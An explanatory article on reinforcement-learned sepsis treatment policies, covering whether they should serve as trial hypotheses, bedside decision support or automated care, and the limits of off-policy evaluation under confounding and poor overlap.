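# Learned treatment policies as hypotheses for clinicians or as automated care

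## Learned treatment policies and the ways they can be used

A learned treatment policy is a rule that an algorithm derives from data for choosing a treatment at each decision point, based on the patient's condition. Researchers usually obtain these rules through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions whose effects may appear only much later. The data are hospital records of what clinicians measured, which treatments they gave, and whether the patient survived.

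A learned policy often disagrees with the clinicians whose decisions are in the records. For the same patient at the same hour, it may recommend more of a drug, less of it, or none. The disagreement may reflect a better treatment that clinicians have overlooked, but it may equally result from information missing from the records or from a choice the researchers made when they set up the problem. Researchers and clinicians differ over whether to review and test the disagreement as a hypothesis or to let the policy direct care.

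Much of this work concerns sepsis. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) calls sepsis a recurring benchmark because clinicians treat it in a sequence of steps, the outcomes are grave, and large collections of records exist.

### Sepsis, fluids and vasopressors

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an out-of-control response to infection. Clinicians diagnose it when a patient has a suspected or confirmed infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades six organ systems, including the lungs, kidneys and circulation. *Development Process of a Clinical Decision Support System for Empiric Antibiotic Therapies* cites an estimate of 48.9 million cases and 11.0 million deaths in 2017, about a fifth of all deaths worldwide.

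In septic shock, the more severe form of sepsis, blood pressure stays low even after adequate fluid. The patient needs a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to keep mean arterial pressure at or above 65 mm Hg, and has a blood lactate level above 2 mmol/L, a sign of disturbed metabolism. Mortality often exceeds 40%, according to *Evolution of Sepsis Management in the Emergency Department*.

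Besides treating the infection, clinicians restore circulation mainly with intravenous fluid, which increases blood volume, and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid collects in the tissues and can damage organs, and high doses of vasopressors can improve blood pressure while injuring the patient in the long run.

The Society of Critical Care Medicine's international guidance on these choices, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), suggests giving at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or 2.4 litres for an 80 kg patient. It recommends an initial pressure target of 65 mm Hg and norepinephrine as the first vasopressor, and it suggests adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose is rising. The guideline panel rates the certainty of evidence as moderate for the pressure target and for adding vasopressin, but low for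 the fluid volume.

After the first 30 mL/kg of fluid, the guidance is looser. If a patient's tissues still lack blood flow, the panel accepts either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy, again on low-certainty evidence. The panel also doesn't specify the norepinephrine dose at which to start vasopressin. *Artificial intelligence in health care* likewise describes the balance between fluids and vasopressors as debated. A learned policy can therefore differ from what most clinicians do here without contradicting any guideline.

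### One patient as a reinforcement learning problem

Suppose an 80 kg patient entered intensive care in septic shock eight hours ago. She has had her 2.4 litres of fluid, she is on a low dose of norepinephrine, and her mean arterial pressure is 58 mmHg. Her clinician can give more fluid, raise the norepinephrine, do both, or wait. In four hours the clinician will face the same choice again, and the patient's condition will depend partly on the decision made now.

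Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, show how to turn such a case into a problem that an algorithm can solve. They took the records of 19,275 intensive care patients with sepsis and divided each stay into four-hour blocks. The state summarizes the patient at the start of a block, using 47 features such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. The action is a pair of doses, one of fluid and one of vasopressors. Fluid has five levels (none and the four quartiles of the doses clinicians prescribed) and vasopressors also have five, which makes 25 possible actions. A policy, written π, assigns an action to every state. It does not control antibiotics or any other treatment. The reward is zero until the last step, when it is positive if the patient survived and negative if she died.

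The quality of a policy is its value, the total reward that patients would collect on average if clinicians followed it:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount factor slightly below one, which makes later rewards count for less. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100, with γ = 0.95. Stays in their data averaged 13 steps, and 21% of patients died, so the value of the clinicians' policy is about 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21), or 30. Learning means searching for a policy with a higher value, which is hard in sepsis because a stay can contain up to 20 decisions but has only one outcome, at the end, which does not show which decisions mattered.

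Sabounchi, Kim and Sakhuja explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Critical Care* that almost all work on learned treatment policies in intensive care uses offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns from a fixed set of past records and never tries a new action on a patient. An algorithm can learn a game by trying moves and losing millions of times, but nobody can let it learn that way on critically ill patients.

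Training on past records avoids experimenting on patients, but it gives the algorithm evidence only about actions that clinicians have taken. When Gottesman and colleagues ran a standard algorithm on their sepsis records, the resulting policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Clinicians treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. Because the records held hardly any comparable patients who went untreated, they gave the algorithm no evidence against withholding treatment, and it ranked that option above treatments with known poor results. In another run, the algorithm could decide only whether to intubate, and it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had identified patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only care it could assign. The excess disappeared once the researchers added fluids and vasopressors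 to the list of actions.

Small technical choices also affect the recommendations. The same team sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, used the cluster as the state, and repeated the procedure with different random starting points. The repeat runs recommended the same treatment as the original run only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original run fell to 14%. The clustering was deliberately crude, and a better summary of the patient should give more consistent results. Still, if a policy changes this much between runs on identical data, its recommendations will often differ from clinicians' decisions for reasons unrelated to medicine.

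### Learning from outcomes and imitating text

A language model trained on medical text can also produce a treatment plan for the patient above, and the plan may look much like the output of a learned treatment policy. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, separates the two by writing down what each kind of training optimises. The treatment problem is to find

π* = arg max E[U(T, X)]

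where X stands for the patient's characteristics, T for the treatment chosen by the policy, and U for how good the result is for the patient. A model that learns from clinicians' notes to write the plan a clinician would have written solves a different problem:

π̂ = arg min KL(π, π₀)

KL measures the distance between two probability distributions, and π₀ is what the clinicians did. This second expression does not include the patient's outcome. If clinicians treat some condition badly, a model that imitates them perfectly will treat it just as badly, while writing fluent medical prose. Weisenthal considers that fluency a danger in itself.

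Developers also use reinforcement learning to train chatbots, but the reward is the user's satisfaction with an answer. They can try out many answers on users and keep the ones that work, because a poor answer usually does little harm, whereas trying out doses on patients requires a trial with ethical oversight. Weisenthal does see a way to train a language model on the treatment problem itself. Follow-up notes could supply the missing information about outcomes, and a penalty could keep the model from departing too far from clinicians' practice. But such a model would still learn from records of past care, with all the difficulties that involves.

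When a model trained only to imitate departs from observed practice, it has made an error by the standard of its training, whereas training on outcomes is meant to find departures that improve those outcomes. A chatbot may still give good advice about sepsis by drawing on published trials, a use Weisenthal accepts, but it cannot retrieve the answer to a question that nobody has studied.

### Three uses of the same policy

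Suppose a policy trained on outcomes recommends more norepinephrine and no more fluid for the patient with a mean pressure of 58, while most clinicians in the records gave similar patients another litre. A hospital or research group could use this recommendation in three quite different ways.

Researchers could turn a learned policy into a treatment hypothesis, for example that in adults with septic shock who have already received 30 mL/kg of fluid, raising the vasopressor dose instead of giving another litre lowers mortality at 90 days. The hypothesis names a group of patients, a change in treatment and an outcome, so a trial can refute it. Nobody's care changes until the trial begins, and researchers can run the trial without the software that suggested the hypothesis.

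The hospital could instead install the policy as decision support. A recommendation then appears on a screen while the patient is being treated, and her clinician decides whether to follow it.

With automated treatment, the system would adjust the infusion pump itself, without a clinician approving each change. In the healthcare literature, Zhao finds some policies that generate hypotheses, some that support a clinician and some that control a device.

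People who favour research use and people who favour decision support both promise that clinicians will review the output, but they mean different things by "review". In research, it means judging whether a rule should be tested in a trial. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure for this, in which clinicians compared patients' simulated courses with their real ones. TheHIV-free sample consisted of cases where a learned sepsis model recommended unexpectedly aggressive treatment or predicted surprisingly good results. Among other faults, the model predicted that patients would leave hospital while still on vasopressors, which is clinically implausible. Reviewers can find such a fault while no patient is waiting for a decision, and researchers can then redesign the study.

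A clinician reviewing a recommendation at the bedside judges whether it suits one patient, often within minutes. She may have information that the policy lacks, for instance that the patient's skin has become mottled, which SCCM lists among the signs of unstable shock. Even a rule that has passed a trial can be wrong for that patient. But she cannot tell from the bedside whether the rule saves lives on average, because one patient's recovery or death is very little evidence of that, so finding a recommendation reasonable does not validate the rule behind it.

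Sabounchi and colleagues want clinicians to keep full authority over treatment, with overrides that are easy to make and logged by the system. Zhao points out that clinicians accept, modify, delay or ignore recommendations, so patients' care comes from a joint policy of human and machine, and a study of decision support has to evaluate that joint policy. Some clinicians will rely on the system too much, and some will stop reading its alerts. Zhao therefore treats human oversight as a matter of degree, and says a study should state when clinicians can override the system and how the analysis treats those overrides.

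### The two positions

The case for treating learned policies as sources of hypotheses runs as follows.

1. Clinicians treat similar septic patients differently, so their records contain many comparisons between treatments.
2. A learning algorithm can search those comparisons systematically, across thousands of patients and every decision point.
3. Records alone cannot prove that a treatment caused a better outcome.
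4. A disagreement between policy and practice is therefore a reason to investigate a treatment, and not yet a reason to give it.

Sabounchi and colleagues describe the existing studies as hypothesis-generating and require prospective evaluation before clinical use. They hope the research will lead to decision support, and they reject autonomous decision-making even as a goal. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) accept that clinicians vary widely in how they manage sepsis. But they judge that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice and less so for discovering new treatments, because the records provide the most information about policies close to what clinicians already do.

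The argument depends most on the third premise. Sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often, so an analysis that misses some part of their sickness can make a helpful treatment look harmful. No statistical test on the records can show that they include every such factor. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* (Li, Li and Li, 2026), which covers pumps that assist a failing heart, similarly concludes that a model may predict outcomes accurately without showing that any action improves them. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, which discusses simulated models of individual patients, finds that current evidence does not justify letting such models enter orders autonomously. It favours using them under a clinician's supervision and comparing them prospectively with standard decisions.

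The case for going further starts from the same variation.

1. Clinicians make different choices for similar patients, so unless the choices are equally good, some patients now receive the worse one.
2. If a learned policy is better than current care, patients who go without it while it awaits testing are worse off.
3. Hospitals should therefore bring good policies to the bedside soon, and perhaps hand some decisions over to them.

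In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) observed that sepsis has no universally agreed treatment and proposed that learned policies could aid intensive care clinicians and improve the chance of survival. Komorowski (2020) went further in *Clinical management of sepsis can be improved by artificial intelligence*, writing that some decisions in sepsis "could soon be left to machines". Komorowski was also the first author of the study that introduced the AI Clinician, the best-known learned policy for sepsis. Garnacho-Montero and Martín-Loeches (2020) disagreed with the title's proposition in a paired editorial of the same name. Komorowski also co-authored the cautious guidelines of 2019, however, so the disagreement does not divide researchers cleanly into two camps.

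The second argument depends on the "if" in its second premise. Let p be the probability that a given policy beats current care, g the number of lives it would save if it does, and l the number that would be lost if it does not. Adopting the policy untested does better than current care, on average, only when p × g exceeds (1 − p) × l. The argument includes no estimate of p, and the policies that withheld treatment from the sickest patients suggest that l can be large.

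Defenders of faster use can fairly reply that current care has not passed this test either. Much of the sepsis guidance rests on low-certainty evidence, and Weisenthal points out that clinicians who learn from experience face the same risk of confounding, because they too rely on uncontrolled observation. Sabounchi and colleagues concede that trials can be hard to justify when a policy departs from accepted practice, so demanding a trial may sometimes amount to rejecting the policy. But Weisenthal also suggests that clinicians do tolerably well despite confounding because they know something about how diseases and drugs work and can discount a pattern that makes no physiological sense. The algorithm that favoured no treatment for the sickest patients had no such check. Weak evidence for current practice makes a trial more worthwhile, but doesn't make any particular alternative more likely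 to be right.

### Zhao's evidence ladder

Uses that differ this much in what they put at risk should not all need the same proof. Zhao structures this idea as an "evidence ladder" of six rungs, in which each higher rung depends on the ones below and replaces none of them.

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the decision problem match clinical reality? | Review by clinicians and others of the states, actions and rewards |
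| Identification | Can past records support the comparison at all? | Checks for rare actions, confounding, missing data and changes over time |
| Estimation | Would the policy improve outcomes on average? | Several estimates from records, with their uncertainty, set against simple baselines |
| Stress testing | Does the result hold when conditions change? | Subgroups, altered assumptions, worst cases |
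| Prospective study | Does the system help in real work? | Silent running, randomization, controlled rollout |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after launch? | Monitoring, repeated audits, response to changes in practice |

The estimation rung relies on off-policy evaluation, which uses records to estimate how patients would have fared under a policy that nobody followed. Silent running, on the fifth rung, means operating a system on live patient data without showing its output to the people giving care.

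Zhao also argues that the more immediate and irreversible an action is, the more evidence it should require. A reminder on a patient's phone costs little and is easy to stop, so a system can reasonably learn by trying different messages. A drug dose acts at once and may do irreversible harm, so it needs prior evidence and close oversight. Zhao does not assign a rung to each of the three uses, but the principle implies an order. A treatment hypothesis changes nobody's care until a trial begins, and the four lower rungs are enough to judge whether the trial is worth running. Decision support reaches a patient within minutes, subject to a clinician's veto, and needs prospective study in the setting where clinicians will use it. Automated treatment removes the veto over each dose, so only the system's own limits and the monitoring on the top rung remain to catch mistakes.

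The ladder is a proposal drawn from a narrative review, and Zhao sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough at any rung. The principle also covers only the harm that an action can do. Withholding a good treatment from a patient in septic shock can also do immediate and irreversible harm, which is what concerns advocates of faster use. The ladder is useful in practice because it gives retrospective results a definite place. Zhao treats a good score on past records as an early result that helps researchers find promising patterns and discard unsupported ones, but that they should not report as clinical improvement. Zhao asks authors to name the highest rung their policy has reached. Few in critical care could name a high one, since Sabounchi and colleagues found no prospective trial in which an AI system that recommends treatments had improved patients' outcomes.

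## What past records can show about a treatment rule that was not followed

Because there are no successful prospective trials, the case for a learned policy in critical care rests mostly on off-policy evaluation. Hospital records show each patient's outcome under the care she received, but not how she would have done under other care. Researchers estimate this from the outcomes of similar patients who did receive the other care. This estimate is valid only under certain conditions, and no amount of data can confirm all of them.

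### Conditions for a causal reading

Y(a) is the outcome a patient would have had under treatment a, and h is everything recorded about her up to the decision. As before, π is the learned policy and π₀ is observed practice. Statisticians usually require three conditions.

1. Consistency: if a patient received treatment a, her recorded outcome is Y(a).
2. Overlap, also called positivity: clinicians sometimes gave each treatment that the policy might choose to patients with the same history. In symbols, π₀(a | h) > 0 wherever π(a | h) > 0.
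3. No hidden confounding: among patients with the same history, the treatment given is unrelated to the outcomes Y(a) they would have had. This has to hold at every decision in the stay.

Consistency fails when one label covers several treatments. In the sepsis data that Gottesman and colleagues used in 2018, the highest dose level includes a long tail of doses, so two patients with the same recorded action may have received very different amounts. Consistency also fails when the recorded time of a treatment is wrong, a problem researchers have studied with simulated patients.

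Researchers can check *overlap*, at least roughly, by counting how often clinicians took each action. Overlap fails outright where clinicians never took an action, and *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) points out that the usual statistical weights are then undefined, because they divide by the probability of that action in ordinary care. But no two intensive care patients have the same 47 measurements, so researchers have to count within groups that some model treats as alike, and the result depends on the model.

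Hidden confounding is a harder problem, because no test on the records can rule it out. The assumption of no hidden confounding often fails in practice, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025). *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) explains why such confounding is so likely in hospitals. Clinicians act on what they see and on what patients tell them, and little of that enters the record as data. Patients in emergency departments often have no earlier record in the hospital's system. Undiagnosed heart failure, for instance, can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore antibiotics, while also making death more likely.

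### A drug with no effect that appears to kill

Suppose a drug has no effect. Of 1,000 patients, 500 are severely ill, and 50% of those die. The other 500 are mildly ill, and 10% of those die. Clinicians give the drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones, and nobody records severity.

| | Severe patients | Mild patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the drug | 400, of whom 200 die | 100, of whom 10 die | 500, of whom 210 die (42%) |
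| Not given the drug | 100, of whom 50 die | 400, of whom 40 die | 500, of whom 90 die (18%) |

An algorithm given only the last column will propose withholding the drug from everyone and predict that mortality will fall from 30% to 18%. If a hospital adopted that policy, mortality would stay at 30%.

The same pattern can hide a real benefit. Suppose the drug prevents a fifth of deaths, so that 40% of severe cases and 8% of mild cases die when treated. Mortality is then 33.6% among treated patients, still far above the 18% among untreated patients. The algorithm again proposes withholding the drug, but this time doing so would raise overall mortality from 25.8% to 30%.

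More patients would not help, because even a million records would only settle the estimates more tightly around 42% and 18%. In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove more generally, for a single decision, that once the data have lost a distinction between patients that the evaluation needs, additional samples cannot recover it. The same problem limits a rule of thumb in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that a narrow interval centred above the value of current practice suggests a policy is safe to deploy, since a million records from this example would produce such an interval.

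### Formulas for off-policy evaluation

Importance sampling reweights the patients in the records so that they resemble patients treated under the new policy. For N patients,

V̂(IS) = (1/N) Σ wᵢRᵢ, with wᵢ = ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_T and ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ)

Here Rᵢ is the total discounted reward of patient i, sₜ is her state at decision t, and aₜ is the treatment she received then. A patient gets more weight if the new policy would have been more likely than her clinicians to treat her as they did. The estimate is correct on average if the three conditions hold, the state contains everything relevant in her history, and π₀ is known. In hospital data π₀ is never known, so researchers estimate it.

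In the example, every treated patient gets a weight of zero under the policy "never give the drug". If severity is unrecorded, each untreated patient appears to have had a 50% chance of going untreated and gets a weight of 2. Estimated mortality is 2 × 90 / 1,000, or 18%. If severity is recorded, the 100 severe untreated patients had only a 20% chance of going untreated and get a weight of 5, while the 400 mild ones get 1.25. The same formula then gives (5 × 50 + 1.25 × 40) / 1,000, or 30%, which is correct.

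The weights are products over many decisions, so a few of them can become enormous. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V̂(WIS) = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This keeps the estimate within the range of observed outcomes. It relies on the same assumptions and adds some bias, which disappears as the sample grows.

The doubly robust estimator adds a model of the outcome. Let Q̂(s, a) be the model's prediction of future reward after treatment a in state s, and V̂(s) the average of those predictions over the treatments that the policy would choose. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, work backwards from a patient's last decision:

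Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

The estimate is the average of V₁ over patients. Each step starts from the outcome model's prediction and adds a weighted correction for the model's error on that patient. When researchers must estimate both π₀ and the outcome model, the estimate still converges to the correct value if one of the two is wrong. Researchers should also use separate groups of patients for evaluating the policy and for learning it and fitting the model.

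A doubly robust estimator offers no protection when both of its models need the same missing variable. In the example without severity, the outcome model predicts 18% mortality without the drug, and untreated patients do die at that rate, so the correction is zero on average. All three estimators therefore give 18%. Zhao treats agreement between estimators as a diagnostic and warns that researchers must still examine the assumptions the estimators share.

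Researchers can also drop the weights and rely on the outcome model alone, for example through fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict the rewards of one fixed policy. This gives estimates that vary less, even for treatments that few patients received. Jiang and Li object that the resulting bias is generally hard to quantify from the data.

In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues compared several of these methods on their sepsis records. The clinicians' policy had a value of about 30 on a scale from −100 to +100, where 51 would have meant that nobody died in a stay of average length. The outcome model alone gave the learned policy a value of about 70. Unweighted importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. A weighted doubly robust estimate was higher for the learned policy than for the clinicians' policy, but it included some of the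 outcome model's overestimation. The advantage disappeared in a weighted estimate that did not use the model.

### Effective sample size

Researchers usually summarize how much evidence is left after reweighting by the effective sample size:

n(eff) = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of patients if all weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one patient has nearly all the weight. In the example with severity recorded, the 500 untreated patients are equivalent to 320 equally weighted ones.

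Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, show that the formula only loosely approximates the true effective sample size. Its value never falls below 1, even when the estimate has infinite variance and is worthless. The formula also ignores outcomes, so it can give the same value for a good estimate of one outcome and a terrible estimate of another. A high value is therefore less reassuring than it looks, although a low value is still a clear warning.

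Most learned policies recommend only one treatment in each state. A patient's weight is then zero unless her clinicians made the recommended choice at every decision. The table assumes 3,855 patients with ten decisions each, and that agreement at one decision is independent of agreement at the others. The last column also assumes 21% mortality and equal weights.

| Agreement at each decision | Histories that match throughout | 95% margin of error for mortality |
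|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,344 | ±2 percentage points |
| 80% | 414 | ±4 percentage points |
| 60% | 23 | ±17 percentage points |

The figure of 3,855 is the size of the test set in the 2018 study, where on average only 25 patients had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues describe this number as "only a few dozen" in their 2019 guidelines. It is close to the bottom row of the table, but this does not mean that clinicians agreed with the policy 60% of the time, because real stays differ in length and short ones match far more easily. The estimate therefore rested on a few unrepresentative patients, whose stays averaged 3.7 four-hour blocks, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 blocks in the whole data set.

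Under one of the weighted estimators, the policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors appeared to beat every other policy, including the clinicians', because the only patients who matched it were those whom clinicians had judged not to need treatment. Importance sampling would in principle correct for this selection by giving huge weights to the few very sick patients who went untreated, but it cannot if the sample contains no such patients.

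Later studies report similarly small effective sample sizes. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) cites an earlier sepsis evaluation in which 2,531 admissions had an effective sample size of 3.33. In the paper's own test on 500 patients, a policy that chose at random had an effective sample size of 1.0, because one patient accounted for almost 99% of the weight.

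A common remedy is to soften the policy. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) evaluates a policy that follows the recommendation with probability 1 − ε and otherwise does what clinicians did. A mismatch then multiplies a patient's weight by ε instead of by zero, so more patients contribute to the estimate. However, the estimate now describes the softened policy, which is closer to observed practice than the learned policy is. Gottesman and colleagues also see a clinical advantage, since a softened policy could give clinicians several options with a level of confidence for each.

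Better estimators can't remove the problem, because Jiang and Li prove that, without extra assumptions about how patients' conditions evolve, the variance of every unbiased estimator has a lower bound that includes the squared weights accumulated over earlier decisions. At 60% agreement, the average squared weight after ten decisions is 1/0.6¹⁰, or about 165. Dividing 3,855 by 165 gives the 23 patients in the table.

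Some researchers avoid weights by using concordance analysis, which plots mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The curve is often U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the two doses agree. This shape is weak evidence for the policy, because Gottesman and colleagues also found it for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. For vasopressors, those two curves were indistinguishable from the learned policy's. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often. On the scale of the plot, most of the doses recommended by all three policies were near zero, so a large difference mainly meant that the patient had received a high dose and was very sick.

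### Refining practice and discovering treatments

Each weight has the clinicians' probability π₀ in its denominator. If clinicians chose a treatment for half of similar patients, each patient who received it represents two. If they chose it for 1%, each represents a hundred, and if they never chose it, the records contain no similar patients who received it. The more novel a recommendation is, the less evidence the records can provide about it. This is a problem for a method whose appeal is that it might find something clinicians have missed. Zhao treats a policy's distance from past practice as an indicator of how much of it remains untested.

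Gottesman and colleagues concluded from this relationship in 2019 that learning from records is better suited to refining existing practice than to discovering new treatments. In support of this, raising agreement from 60% to 90% per decision multiplies the number of matching histories by almost 60. But even refinements are difficult to evaluate over a whole stay. The group also tested the most conventional fixed policy possible, which in every state takes the action that clinicians took most often, and found that only 167 of the 3,855 patients had treatment that matched it throughout.

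The number of decisions that a proposal covers matters as much as its novelty. Suppose that at one point in care, clinicians raise the vasopressor dose for 30% of patients and give the other 70% another litre of fluid. Among 3,855 patients, about 1,157 would have received the higher dose. A hypothesis that everyone should receive it would change the care of most patients, but it would still have ample overlap with past practice. The OVISS study examined a question of this kind, when to add vasopressin. Limiting a proposal to one decision means estimating the effect of one change followed by usual care, and giving up the search for an optimal sequence. That is a reasonable trade-off for a treatment hypothesis, because a trial can test one change more easily than a policy with 25 options every four hours.

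Refinements also tend to have small effects. Detecting a drop in mortality from 21% to 20% by comparing two separate groups takes about 25,000 patients in each group at the usual error rates, while detecting a drop from 21% to 16% takes fewer than 1,000 in each.

More seriously, staying close to practice does not protect against hidden confounding. In the example of the useless drug, clinicians treated exactly half the patients, so overlap was nearly ideal, yet the conclusion was wrong. The 2019 guidelines raise confounding as a separate question for readers of such studies, but their conclusion about refinement is based only on sample size and therefore concerns precision.

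*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), a study of stroke care, shows that a modest, well-supported question can still produce a misleading answer. Rhee used data from 44,894 patients in Korean tertiary hospitals to train policies that chose among six options for drugs that prevent blood clots, some combined with statins. The reward was based on disability after three months. The effective sample size was only 0.21% of the data, or about 94 patients, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation. A conservative algorithm appeared to beat the clinicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), which corresponds to about 0.06 points on a disability scale from 0 to 6.

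Rhee then asked how much of the reward reflected how ill patients had been on arrival. A model using only information from before treatment predicted about 70% of the variation in their later disability. Rhee then rewarded the policy for outcomes better than this prediction and adjusted an early-deterioration penalty in the same way. With both changes, the advantage shrank to 0.0025 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The adjustment may have removed some true benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate, but that is too little to restore the original result.

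Before that adjustment, Rhee had computed an E-value of 18. An E-value measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain a finding away, and 18 would normally be very reassuring. But the finding was still biased by stroke severity, which the registry had recorded. Rhee also calculated the E-value in an unusual way, dividing the effect by its standard error, so a tiny effect measured precisely gets a high score. The study shows how an analysis can go wrong, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens. Rhee treats the remaining differences between mild and severe strokes as hypotheses to test in a trial.

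The 2019 conclusion therefore needs a qualification. Estimates from records are more precise for changes that resemble existing practice, but they may be confounded, and a refinement suggested by records is still a hypothesis. The same group came close to saying this in 2018, when they thought current algorithms were suited to suggesting small changes worth exploring further. They also considered it unethical not to use data that could improve patients' health.

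### Conservative algorithms

An ordinary algorithm picks the treatment with the highest estimated value. Estimates for rarely used treatments are the most uncertain, so some will be far too high, and the algorithm picks those. This error produced the policies that withheld treatment from the sickest patients, and conservative algorithms are designed to prevent it.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training objective:

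minimize α { E[Q(s, a)] under π − E[Q(s, a)] under π₀ } + ½ E[(prediction error)²]

The penalty lowers the values of treatments the learned policy favours and raises the values of those that clinicians chose. α sets its strength. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, the error term keeps the values of treatments that are common in the data from moving much, so the penalty mostly lowers the values of unsupported ones. If a policy always chooses one treatment in a given state, the penalty there is proportional to 1/π₀ − 1, where π₀ is the probability that clinicians chose that treatment. This expression equals 1 if they chose it half the time and 99 if they chose it 1% of the time.

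Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough penalty weight α, the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. This helps protect against errors from sparse data. But the penalty grows as the policy departs from the treatments in the records, so the algorithm is also less likely to discover anything new.

The proof assumes that the recorded rewards and transitions are those the policy would produce, so it doesn't cover hidden confounding. In the drug example, withholding the drug was common, so the penalty on it is small, and the algorithm still finds 18% mortality without the drug and 42% with it. As data accumulate, the α needed for the guarantee falls towards zero, but the comparison remains confounded. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) describes hidden confounding and poor coverage of actions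 as separate problems, and finds that conservative Q-learning does not handle hidden confounding. Zhao likewise writes that such algorithms reduce extrapolation but "cannot repair unidentified causal effects".

Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, tried to extend the conservative approach to handle confounding. Different situations can produce identical records. For example, the table's 42% and 18% could arise because the drug kills people, or because it is useless and doctors give it to the sick. The paper's method trains several models on the same data, each with different hidden factors, and penalizes treatments whose value differs between the models, a disagreement that does not shrink with more data.

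They tested it on more than 33,000 intensive care stays. They deleted up to 14 variables, such as age and diagnosis, before training, then used the deleted variables to evaluate the policies. With nothing deleted, conservative Q-learning scored 68.2 and simple imitation of clinicians 65.4. With all 14 deleted, the scores were 59.3 and 59.6, so conservative Q-learning lost its advantage over imitation. The new method did better, at 62.2, but still lost more than five points compared with having the variables. It also considers only the worlds its models represent, and nobody can tell from the records whether the true one is among them.

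### Sensitivity analysis

Another approach is to allow for possible hidden confounding and calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn a result. Namkoong and colleagues measure its strength with a number, Γ. If two patients look identical in the records, one patient's odds of receiving a treatment are at most Γ times the other's. Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding.

In the drug example, mortality among the untreated is 18%. The mortality that the treated patients would have had without the drug, q, is unknown. A given Γ restricts the odds of q to between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds of 18%. Half the patients were treated, so mortality under "never give the drug" is 9% + q/2.

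| Γ | Possible mortality if nobody gets the drug |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 14% to 24% |
| 3.3 | 12% to 30% |
| 16 | 10% to 48% |

Actual mortality was 30%, so the claim that withholding treatment saves lives holds until Γ reaches 3.3. Statisticians call this threshold the design sensitivity. In the example, the odds of treatment were 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones, a ratio of 16, so the claim fails. An analyst without data on severity could not calculate this ratio, so Namkoong and colleagues advise asking the clinicians who make such decisions for a plausible value. The analysis is useful because it turns an unstated assumption into a number that experts can debate, but the number still comes from outside the records.

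The possible bias grows very fast over a sequence of decisions. Namkoong and colleagues describe a case in which treatment has no effect and a hidden factor, present in half the patients, entirely determines who does well. With Γ = 2, clinicians treat 59% of patients who have the factor and 41% of those who don't. After one decision, 59% of treated patients do well, against 41% of untreated ones. After ten independent decisions, 97% of the patients treated every time do well, against 3% of those never treated, so a mild bias at each step makes a treatment with no effect look almost perfectly effective.

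For this reason they limit their method to cases where hidden factors influence only one decision, such as whether to give antibiotics on arrival. In a simulation of that choice with a true Γ of 5, their method identified the better policy up to a Γ of 5.6, while a cruder bound failed at 1.75. The restriction is plausible for a first dose of antibiotics, but much less so for fluids and vasopressors, because a clinician looks at the patient again before each change.

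Researchers sometimes use proxies instead, which are recorded measurements related to the hidden factor. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this worked in simulated problems, including one where the best dose depended on a patient's hidden sensitivity to the drug. The method requires proxies that carry enough information about the hidden factor, and researchers cannot confirm that from the records either.

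### What trying the treatments would add

Kumar and colleagues note that when a reinforcement learning algorithm can act, it corrects an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action and observing the result. In medicine, this would supply the overlap missing from past records by giving patients treatments that clinicians had rarely or never used.

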